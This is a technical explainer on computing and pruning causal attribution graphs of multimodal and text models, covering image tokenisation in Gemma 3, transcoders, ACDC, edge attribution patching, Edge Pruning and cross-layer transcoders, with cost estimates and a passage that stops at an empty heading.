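# Computing and pruning causal graphs of multimodal models: layers, image tokens and features

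## What a causal graph of a multimodal model contains

A causal graph of a neural network shows how the network computed a particular output from a particular input. Its nodes represent parts of the internal computation, and its arrows represent the effect of one part on another. These graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained networks do by analyzing their internal computations. Most of the graphs describe language models processing text. Graphs of multimodal models, which accept images (and sometimes audio) as well as text, came later and are much larger because of the images.

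Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, drew such graphs for a photograph of a sea otter. They gave the photograph and the words "This is the image of a" to Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google that takes images and text and produces text. The model continued with "sea", at a probability above 90%, and then with "otter". The model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each graph explains a single output token, so explaining "sea otter" required two graphs.

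### From photograph to token positions

Inside the model, every token is a vector (a list of 2,560 numbers in Gemma-3-4B) and occupies one slot in a sequence, called its token position. For text, the model has a table with one vector for each of about 262,000 vocabulary entries, but it has no such table for photographs. According to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026), most multimodal models instead use a connector to join an encoder already trained on images to a language model already trained on text.

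For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) between them describe the whole route:

1. Software resizes the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. These are the image patches, and there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 of them.
2. The vision encoder, a network of about 417 million parameters called SigLIP, turns each patch into a vector.
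3. The connector averages neighbouring vectors until a grid of 16 by 16 remains, then multiplies each one by a matrix so that it has the width the language model needs.

The image becomes 256 tokens in the same sequence as the tokens for "This is the image of a". Each image token nominally covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, but the encoder has already mixed information from all over the picture into every patch's vector. A token that nominally covers water may well contain some information about the otter's whiskers.

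The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) is one exception to the blueprint. It has no vision encoder, and a single matrix maps raw squares of 48 by 48 pixels straight into the language model. Harwath and colleagues varied the text before an image in this model and found that the image vectors hardly changed until about layer 12, so the early layers may be doing the work of an encoder. The graphs of Gemma 3 start at the finished image tokens and leave out everything inside the vision encoder. A graph of an encoder-free model would include that visual processing.

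### Layers and the residual stream

From this point on, image tokens and text tokens go through the same machinery, a stack of 34 layers in Gemma-3-4B. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a simple feed-forward network). Write $x_{l,t}$ for the vector at position $t$ on entry to layer $l$. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, the layer computes

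$$m_{l,t} = x_{l,t} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_{l,h}(x_l)_t, \qquad x_{l+1,t} = m_{l,t} + \text{MLP}_l(m_{l,t}).$$

The plus signs mean that attention and the MLP each add to the vector at a position rather than overwrite it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer subtracts it. Because the input to each layer is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much each earlier part contributed to it. Without this additive structure, the arrows of a causal graph would have no obvious meaning.

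Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, indexed by $h$ above. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over positions (its attention pattern), takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream. A text position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Image tokens in Gemma 3 can attend to one another regardless of order, so arrows between image positions can run in either direction.

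The MLP processes each position separately. In Gemma-3-4B, it maps the vector of 2,560 numbers to 10,240 neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to 2,560 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Any information from the photograph that helped to produce "otter" must therefore have moved from an image position to a text position through an attention head.

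### Why the nodes are features

Most neurons make poor nodes for a causal graph, although they look like the natural choice. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons as often polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Knowing that neuron 5,012 contributed to "otter" would therefore be of little use, even if it were true.

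Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space, usually a combination of many neurons, that is active on few inputs and often has a meaning people can name. Dunefsky and colleagues examined one in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and listed the vocabulary entries that would activate it most: oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko and kowski. The feature evidently picks out European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

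In the sea otter graphs, Yang and colleagues found a feature that responds to images of sea lions, another for animals with "sea" in their names (urchins, slugs, cucumbers), and one for the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. The sea lion feature was already active in the graph for "sea", before that word was in the text, and they suggest that it reflects visual resemblance alone. These labels are human judgements based on the inputs that activate each feature most. Yang and colleagues became more confident in some of them only after running another 30 sea otter pictures through the model.

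Two kinds of auxiliary network find features, and they are easy to confuse because they have the same form. Both take a vector $x$ and compute

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f(x) + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $f(x)$ is much longer than $x$, with one entry per feature, and training pushes nearly all its entries to zero on any given input. Each row of $W_e$ detects one feature. Each column of $W_d$ is what that feature adds to the output when it is active. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, locate the whole difference in the target $y$ that $\hat{y}$ has to match:

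- For a **sparse autoencoder**, $y = x$. The network reconstructs the activations it received.
- For a **transcoder**, $y = \text{MLP}(x)$. The network receives the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output.

A sparse autoencoder thus describes what the stream contains at some point, and a transcoder describes what an MLP did to it. This difference matters a great deal for drawing graphs. If one autoencoder feature sits before an MLP and another after it, thousands of nonlinear neurons lie between them, so any estimate of how the first affects the second holds only for the input at hand. A transcoder replaces those neurons. The effect of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same position, when it passes directly along the residual stream, is the earlier feature's activation times a constant computed from the weights.

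Transcoders are more convenient than sparse autoencoders, and the limited evidence so far suggests that their features are no worse. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small research model, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, which is no real difference at that sample size. On Gemma-3-4B, Damianos and colleagues found that transcoders left 4.9% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, and sparse autoencoders left 4.8%.

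### Nodes, edges, paths and circuits

An attribution graph, as Ameisen and colleagues define it, has four kinds of node. Input nodes represent the image and text tokens. Feature nodes represent transcoder features that were active on this input, with a separate node for each position where a feature was active. Output nodes represent the logits of likely next tokens. Error nodes represent the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a backward trace stops when it reaches one.

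An edge is a direct effect, meaning the amount that one node adds to another with no other feature in between. A direct effect can still span many layers and positions. For example, attention heads can carry it from an image position in layer 10 to the last text position in layer 22. To make these amounts simple sums, researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they took on the input being analyzed. As a result, the graph shows what a head carried from the image to the text, but not why the head attended to that part of the image.

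A path is a chain of edges that carries an indirect effect. For example, suppose a "wet fur" feature at an image position adds 2 to a "sea otter" feature at the last text position, whose inputs total 5. The "sea otter" feature then adds 1.5 to the logit for "otter". The "wet fur" feature supplied two fifths of the "sea otter" feature's input, so its indirect effect on the logit is two fifths of 1.5, or 0.6. If it also has a direct edge of 0.3 to the logit, its total effect is 0.9.

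That figure describes the graph, and researchers can test it on the original model by ablation, which means removing the activation or replacing it with another value and measuring how the output changes. If removing the fur feature lowers the logit for "otter" by about 0.9, the graph is faithful on this point. The drop may differ, because removing the feature can also change the attention patterns that the graph held fixed. Researchers can also ablate inputs. Damianos and colleagues removed the ten image patches that their method ranked highest for a word in a caption and measured how far the word's probability dropped. As a control, they applied the same procedure to questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" paired with irrelevant photographs, and it changed almost nothing.

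"Circuit" is the loosest of these terms. Dunefsky and colleagues use it for a subgraph responsible for most of a model's behaviour on some task. Yang and colleagues use it for the simplified drawing that human experts make by merging features with similar roles into shared nodes. In both senses, a circuit is much smaller than the full graph and starts out as a hypothesis. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by several interpretability groups, compare an attribution graph to an execution trace. The graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it cannot show directly how the model adds numbers in general. The sea otter graphs likewise concern one photograph, and they don't show whether the same features would be at work for a different otter.

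### Three ways to grow, and two problems

The number of feature nodes depends on the number of layers, the number of token positions and the number of features active at each layer and position. The size of the transcoder's dictionary matters less, because inactive features do not become nodes. Yang and colleagues let each transcoder keep only its 48 strongest features at each position. Over 34 layers, that allows up to 1,632 feature nodes per position, or about 418,000 for the otter photograph's 256 image tokens. The layer count and the limit of 48 stay the same for any photograph, but adding image tokens lengthens the sequence, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of its length.

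Some multimodal models generate images from text. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced one of these, FLUX.1, which starts from noise and removes it over several steps. Its first 19 blocks keep two streams of tokens, one for the image (1,024 positions at the resolution used in the paper) and one for the prompt (512 positions). Each stream has its own weights, and the two exchange information only through a shared attention step. FLUX.1 doesn't predict a next word, so each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step.

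In either kind of model, the full graph is hard to compute and hard to read. One backward pass, the gradient calculation used in training, gives all the edges into one target, so a complete graph needs a backward pass for every feature node. Mazur and colleagues call this infeasible for FLUX.1. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a short text prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, and that after pruning (deleting the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output) a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Yang and colleagues' pruned graphs usually keep fewer than 2,000 features, less than one in 200 of the candidates that a single image can supply.

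Both problems are handled by leaving things out, but pruning can only choose among edges that have already been computed. When researchers save money by computing incoming edges for only some features, then even before pruning begins, the graph is missing everything that fed the other features, including the part of the photograph behind them.

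## 2023 to 2024: circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks

The first automated methods could test every edge because their graphs were small, with each node representing a whole attention head or MLP block rather than a feature. Researchers had previously found circuits by hand, replacing activations one at a time and observing the output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated that search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with the ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) algorithm. They ran it on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

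A short count gives the size of the graph. Each head reads the residual stream three times: two readings (the query and the key) settle where the head attends, and the third (the value) settles what it carries. Because the stream is a sum, the token embeddings and every earlier head and MLP each send one edge to each of these inputs. In layer $l$, counting from zero, there are $1+13l$ earlier senders and 36 head inputs. The MLP also receives edges from the 12 heads of its own layer, and the final output receives 157. The total is

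$$\sum_{l=0}^{11}\big[36(1+13l) + (13+13l)\big] + 157 = 32{,}491,$$

which Conmy and colleagues round to 32,000. The length of the prompt appears nowhere in the sum.

### ACDC: one experiment per edge

ACDC needs a task and two sets of prompts. One of the tasks was Greater-Than, with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so they give the model no reason to avoid particular endings. The algorithm then runs as follows:

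1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Start at the output and work back towards the input. For each edge, replace what the sender contributes to the receiver with the stored corrupted value, and run the clean prompts.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the full model, using the KL divergence (zero when two distributions are identical). If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
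4. Go on to the next edge, with all deletions so far still in place.

ACDC needs one forward pass per edge for each batch of prompts, or about 32,000 passes for GPT-2 Small, and no backward passes. On Greater-Than, it kept 68 edges, or 0.2% of the total. Earlier manual work had found all 68, which is reassuring, although Conmy and colleagues caution that the manual circuits they compared against were probably imperfect.

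The order in which ACDC tests edges can change the circuit it finds. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, the first one tested looks dispensable, so ACDC deletes its edges. The second then looks essential, and the finished circuit includes only the second of the two. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the result in one of their tasks. ACDC also tended to miss heads that make the correct answer less likely, and its results depended heavily on the metric and the choice of corrupted activations.

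Every new behaviour also needs a new search. To avoid this, *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove edges and rewards it for keeping the circuit faithful to the full model. A single frozen policy found circuits for the twelve behaviours used in training and transferred to held-out behaviours without a new search.

### Edge attribution patching: one gradient for all edges

Later in 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy replaced the 32,000 experiments with an estimate. Let $r_u(x)$ be what component $u$ adds to the stream on the clean prompt $x$, and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ what it adds on the corrupted prompt. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes the input of $v$ by the difference between them. To first order, the metric $F$ then changes by

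$$\Delta F_{u \to v} \approx \big(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}.$$

The input of $v$ is a sum, so the gradient is the same for every term in it, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all receivers. Two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, give the differences. Scoring each edge then takes one dot product. The researcher ranks the edges by score and chooses how many to keep, which determines the circuit's sparsity.

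The estimate is accurate when the change is small or the model is nearly linear between the two prompts, but often neither is true. If a later component is saturated, so that small changes in its input barely change its output, the gradient is near zero even when a full replacement would change the answer. The method also scores each edge with all the others intact, so it ignores interactions between edges.

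Most of its successors try to improve the gradient. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution technique. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, also cites EAP-GP, a variant meant to address saturation.

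### Edge Pruning: a trained mask

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turned the search into a training problem. They froze the model's weights and gave every edge a trainable number $z$ between 0 and 1. The input of component $i$ becomes

$$\sum_{j} \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big],$$

where $y_j$ is the clean output of an earlier component and $\tilde{y}_j$ the corrupted one. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty for falling short of a target sparsity, which rises from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. At the end, a cut-off rounds each mask to 0 or 1. A second set of masks can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges together. Without it, the runs had trouble reaching high sparsity.

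Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the masked model, plus the activations on the corrupted prompts. The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of edges. The masked model needs more memory than the original because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the software has to store all of those outputs separately instead of keeping one running sum.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on a task with prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Each circuit kept roughly 1,100 edges (96.6% sparsity), and each run used one H100 GPU.

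| Method | Passes per batch or training steps, GPT-2 Small | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | about 32,000 forward passes | 5 h 13 min | too slow to run | 0.92 |
| Edge attribution patching | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | 21 s | 3 h 24 min | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 3,000 training steps | 46 min | 51 min | 0.25 |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this sparsity the circuits from ACDC and edge attribution patching were worse than chance. The gap was much smaller on simpler tasks. On Greater-Than, edge attribution patching worked better than ACDC at very high sparsity, and still worked fairly well at 99.5%.

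The largest test of Edge Pruning was on CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 3,872,820 edges. ACDC had taken about 0.6 seconds per edge on GPT-2 Small. At that speed it would need 26 days for CodeLlama's edges, and longer in practice, because each pass through a model a hundred times larger is much slower. Edge Pruning ran for 6,000 steps, which took about 35 hours on 32 H100s. For evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True", it kept 1,041 edges when the prompt contained an instruction, and accuracy fell from 82% to 79.25%. When the prompt contained worked examples, it kept 1,464 edges and accuracy fell from 89.25% to 87.25%.

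Those circuits leave out over 99.96% of the model's edges, but the remaining thousand or so are still hard to interpret, and Bhaskar and colleagues explained only a small region of one circuit. When they repeated the training on GPT-2 Small from 12 random starting points, the resulting circuits were about equally faithful, but any two typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges. They suggested running edge attribution patching first to reduce the computation, and a later hybrid study tested this combination.

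### What merging the positions hides

In all these graphs, a head is one node for the entire prompt, and cutting an edge replaces the sender's contribution at every token position. Conmy and colleagues treat a separate node per position as an option, but it takes much more computation. For a model shaped like GPT-2 Small, 256 positions would increase the number of edges from 32,491 to 8.3 million, not counting the links that attention makes between positions.

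Merging is tolerable for a short sentence, because a researcher can inspect the few words that a head attends to. Much more information is lost with the sea otter photograph, which has 256 image tokens. An edge from a head in layer 10 to the MLP in layer 12 would show that information passed between them, but not whether it came from the otter's fur or from the water.

Merging positions can also change which edges pruning keeps. Edge attribution patching sums an edge's scores over positions, so effects of +2 at the fur and −2 at the water cancel, and the method removes the edge even though it matters at both. ACDC can keep too much, because an edge that matters at one position stays in the circuit at all 256. The circuit then allows far more computation than its edge count suggests.

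*Position-Aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a 2025 paper that *CircuitKIT* cites, addressed token positions in automated circuit discovery. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) restored positions to the graph in two stages, using the text model Gemma-2 2B. Their prompts gave a few examples, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new country. In the first stage, the only nodes were positions in the prompt. To cut the edge from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values that B reads from A, in every layer and head at once, with those from a prompt of random words.

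In the first circuit, each answer reads only its own question, and the last position reads the answers and the new question. This circuit reached at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, country capitals and capitalising words. Adding edges between the examples brought every task to at least 90% with ten examples in the prompt. In the second stage, a gradient method identified the individual heads, each labelled with its layer, starting position and end position. The edges between examples were mostly in the lower half of the network, and those that gathered the answers were mostly higher up.

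This order of work keeps the graph small because the search over heads starts from a short list of position pairs, but it relies on the prompts having a template. Bakalova and colleagues could treat all the tokens of a country's name as one position because the name always has the same role. Image token 100, however, may fall on fur in one photograph and on water in the next, so a position circuit averaged over many photographs would mean little unless someone first matched up their contents.

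### Vi-CD: edge circuits in vision transformers

Żukowska and colleagues adapted ACDC to images in a method called Vi-CD, in which each node covers all the image patches. They applied it to ViT-B, an image classifier, and to the image encoder of OpenCLIP, which matches images with captions. Neither network generates text, unlike the multimodal models in which other researchers have compared circuits for image and text tasks.

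Corrupting a photograph is harder than changing a word in a sentence, because the object has to be removed and the result still has to look like a photograph. Żukowska and colleagues used images in which software had replaced the object with plausible background. For each class, they took 128 images that the model classified correctly. They also gave all the heads in a layer a single shared input node. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, this reduces the number of edges from 32,491 to about 2,000, using the same counting method as for GPT-2 Small above. The rest of the procedure follows ACDC, but uses the score of the correct class instead of the KL divergence.

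On ViT-B, the circuits kept almost perfect accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of the edges, perhaps 200. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and plain edge attribution patching did little better than deleting edges at random. These results strongly favor testing edges one at a time, at least on graphs small enough to allow it. Each edge still takes compute to test, which Żukowska and colleagues name as the main obstacle to larger models.

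Circuits can also help defend a model against typographic attacks, which place a word on a picture so that the model reports the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuit behind such attacks in OpenCLIP and suppressed the direction of the attack along the circuit's edges. The success rate of attacks with large text fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. The suppression used a separate direction for every patch, so the intervention distinguished between positions even though the graph did not.

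Different samples of images from one class gave circuits with a Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.6 to 0.8, which Żukowska and colleagues take as a sign of redundancy in the model. The inpainting is a more serious limit for studying visual evidence, because it leaves the background the same in both versions of an image. Edges that carry only background information therefore show no difference, and the method deletes them. Żukowska and colleagues count this as an advantage, since they want circuits for objects. But if a model recognised sea otters partly by the kelp around them, the circuit would not show it.

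### Nodes first, edges afterwards

The number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so the edge search takes much less computation if nodes are removed first. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, December 2025) trained masks on nodes of several sizes at once: whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads, and single neurons. GPT-2 Small needs 55,465 of these masks. If training switches off a block, everything inside it is removed too.

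Haider and colleagues report a peak memory use of 6.3 GB for their method, compared with 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning and 72.8 GB for edge attribution patching. The last figure mostly reflects their set-up, because they loaded the whole dataset as one batch. Their run took 350 seconds. The times they list for the two older methods match those of Bhaskar and colleagues to the second, so the speed comparison may mix different hardware. The low memory use allowed them to prune Llama 3.1-8B on a single 40 GB GPU.

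On the task with Juana and Kristi, the method removed half of GPT-2 Small's MLP blocks and about three quarters of the neurons in the first MLP layers, while the circuits from Edge Pruning kept them all. The method's circuits were about as accurate as Edge Pruning's (95.8% against 95.2%), but their output probabilities were further from the full model's (a KL divergence of 0.47 against 0.17).

Haider and colleagues then pruned edges between the surviving parts, because node masks don't show which parts feed into which. For the same task, this raised the share of removed edges from 93.4% to 97.1% and needed 1.3 GB of extra memory. For a task on gendered pronouns, the share rose from 95.2% to 98.8%, and pruning edges used less memory than pruning nodes. No mask is specific to a token position, so an image would add no masks to train, but the finished circuit could not show which part of the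 image mattered.

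## 2024 to 2025: graphs of features, and the cost of computing them

A circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks shows which parts of a model pass information to one another, but not what that information is. Features are better nodes for identifying the information, but there are far more of them. The first feature circuits scored their nodes and edges using experiments and gradients, the methods already used for heads.

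The experimental version set each active feature to zero in turn and recorded the change in the model's performance. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that the number of forward passes grows with the number of active features, so this method takes a lot of compute even for a small model.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small research model. They treated each feature at each token position as a node. One of their tasks was to choose "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They first estimated every node's effect from gradients, as edge attribution patching does. The estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so they switched to integrated gradients with ten steps, which was feasible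 because the model was small.

In circuits of features, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on these tasks, whereas circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because some of the nodes were error nodes, each containing all that an autoencoder failed to reconstruct at one place in the model. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

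### Making the model linear between features

The edges in these circuits were still estimates, because of the nonlinear neurons between autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLPs with transcoders and traced individual paths back from a chosen feature. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues turned this into a method for drawing a whole graph. For each prompt, they build a "local replacement model":

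1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Swap each MLP for its transcoder, so that the MLP's output becomes a sum of decoder vectors, one for each active feature.
3. Add the transcoder's error back as a fixed vector at every layer and position.
4. Hold the attention patterns at their recorded values. What remains of each head is linear.
5. Hold the normalisation fixed. Before each attention and MLP part, a model rescales its vectors by a number computed from the vectors themselves (the simplified equations for a layer left this out). Once that number is a constant, the rescaling is linear too.

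The error vectors matter because transcoders make mistakes that build up from layer to layer. Without these vectors, a model built with the best transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model gave the same top prediction as the original on only about 50% of test prompts. Adding the vectors makes the two models agree exactly on the prompt under study, but they agree by construction, so this isn't evidence that they work in the same way.

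The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. The input to a feature $t$, before the threshold, is therefore a plain sum:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} + \text{constant},$$

where $s$ runs over the earlier features, the input tokens and the error nodes. Each term is one incoming edge.

### The weight of an edge

For an edge from one feature to another,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = e_t^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, d_s.$$

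The activation $a_s$ is how strongly the source feature is active on this prompt. The decoder vector $d_s$ is what the source adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. The Jacobian matrix $J_{s \to t}$ maps a vector from the source's layer and position to the target's through the frozen model. The encoder vector $e_t$ is the direction the target feature detects, so the dot product with it gives the source's contribution to the target. If the source is an input token or an error node, its vector replaces $a_s d_s$.

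In the simplest case, both features are at the same position and the effect passes straight along the residual stream. Apart from normalisation constants, the weight is then $d_s \cdot e_t$, which is the same for every prompt. If the effect passes through an attention head, the weight also includes the head's attention weight, which depends on the prompt. Suppose the "wet fur" feature from the otter example has an activation of 8, a head at the last text position gives the fur's position an attention weight of 0.25, and the dot product after the head's matrix is 1. The edge is then 8 × 0.25 × 1 = 2.

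A real edge usually combines many such routes. At each layer, a vector can stay in the residual stream or pass through any head, and $J$ is the sum over all sequences of these steps. In a model with 12 heads per layer, like GPT-2 Small, a vector that ends at the position where it started has 13 options at each layer. Ten layers give $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, paths.

### One backward pass per target

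Nobody has to list those paths. Write $F_l$ for the combined effect of all the frozen heads in layer $l$, acting on the whole sequence at once. Each layer multiplies the stream by $(I + F_l)$, where $I$ stands for staying in place. Ten layers give

$$(I + F_{10})(I + F_9)\cdots(I + F_1).$$

Multiplying out the brackets would give a separate term for every path, but a computer can instead apply the brackets one after another in ten steps.

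The backward pass starts with the encoder vector $e_t$ at the target's layer and position and carries it back through the frozen layers. The software blocks the gradient at all MLP outputs, so the pass never goes through another feature and the result contains only direct effects. At every earlier layer and position, the pass produces a vector that gives the target's sensitivity to anything added there. The edge from a source is the dot product of this vector with the source's decoder vector, times the source's activation. A single pass therefore gives all the incoming edges of one target.

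Edge attribution patching needed only one backward pass for the entire graph because it scored every edge by its effect on one output. An attribution graph needs the direct effect on each feature separately, so it takes one backward pass per feature. The extra passes make the weights exact and show what feeds each feature.

The weights are exact only for the local replacement model. To test how well they carry over to the original model, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore a better guide to a feature's effects a few layers later than to its effects in the last layers.

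### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns makes the sums possible but leaves out part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph contains edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but omits the reason a head attended to that word, which is presumably that "Aunt" came before it.

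A worse case was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens after "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model made that choice through attention. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this problem made their graphs "essentially useless". Graphs for questions about an image would have the same problem if the hard part were finding the right place to look.

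An attention score depends on two vectors, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. Explaining the score in terms of features means assigning weights to pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of features. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features and graphs, lists a tool from the group OpenMOSS that adds attention to circuit tracing. It is still common to hold attention fixed, as Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) do in *CLT-Forge*, a software library. They call attention attribution an important next step.

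Inactive features are also missing from the graphs. If a model answers a question because something suppressed a "can't answer" feature, that feature has no node and the suppression has no edge. Researchers can add the node by hand, but only if they already suspect that the feature matters.

### How the graph grows

Let $L$ be the number of layers, $T$ the number of token positions and $k$ the number of features active at each layer and position. The number of feature nodes is

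$$n = L\,T\,k.$$

A feature can receive an edge only from an earlier layer and, in text, only from the same or an earlier position. Each restriction removes roughly half of the pairs, leaving about $n^2/4$ candidate edges. The number of backward passes is $n$ plus the number of output nodes.

If 48 features are active at every layer and position (the upper limit that Yang and colleagues set), a ten-token text prompt in a model with the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B has 34 × 10 × 48 = 16,320 feature nodes. There are 561 ordered pairs of layers and 55 allowed pairs of positions, so there are 561 × 55 × 48², or about 71 million, candidate edges between features. The table repeats the calculation for longer prompts, with ten output nodes. The last column assumes a square matrix of feature-to-feature weights, with two bytes per entry.

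| Token positions | Feature nodes | Candidate edges | Backward passes | Size of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,320 | 71 million | 16,330 | 0.5 GB |
| 20 | 32,640 | 271 million | 32,650 | 2.1 GB |
| 100 | 163,200 | 6.5 billion | 163,210 | 53 GB |

Ameisen and colleagues describe the computation as linear in the number of active features, which is right for the number of passes. But each pass covers the whole sequence, so it requires more arithmetic as the prompt gets longer. Doubling the prompt length doubles the number of passes and roughly doubles the arithmetic in each, so the total roughly quadruples. The arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the length in each pass, and therefore with the cube across all passes. Text prompts for circuit tracing are often a single sentence, which keeps the computation manageable, but one image adds hundreds of positions.

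Batching makes the passes faster without reducing the total arithmetic. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) explains that one batched pass can hold many targets, each in its own slot. With 256 targets per batch, the 16,330 passes for ten tokens become 64 batched passes, but the GPU needs enough memory for 256 copies of the gradient.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Changing the features can also shrink the graph. With ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, the same concept often reappears in layer after layer. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next.

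Their solution was the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still takes its input at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $l$ is the sum of contributions from all features up to that point:

$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_d^{\,l' \to l}\, f_{l'}.$$

The edge formula changes only slightly, with each edge now summing the contributions of all the decoder vectors between source and target. On the Copenhagen prompt, the seven steps collapsed into features at layer 1. The average path from input to output, weighted by strength, had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with ten million features.

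Shorter chains are also less likely to break. If a per-layer transcoder misses the Copenhagen feature at one layer, the trace can stop there. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens with the cross-layer version and 37% with the per-layer version. The rest came from error nodes.

These graphs are also smaller. In the largest run on the 18-layer model, 88 features were active per token on average. At that rate, ten tokens would give 880 feature nodes and about 190,000 candidate edges. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average was 235, which gives 2,350 nodes and 1.4 million edges. (These are different models from Gemma-3-4B, so the comparison with 16,320 nodes is only rough.)

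The disadvantage is that the cross-layer graph may collapse a chain of steps that the original model performs. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it. The shorter graph could therefore be less informative about how visual information develops through a model's layers.

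### What the features cost to train

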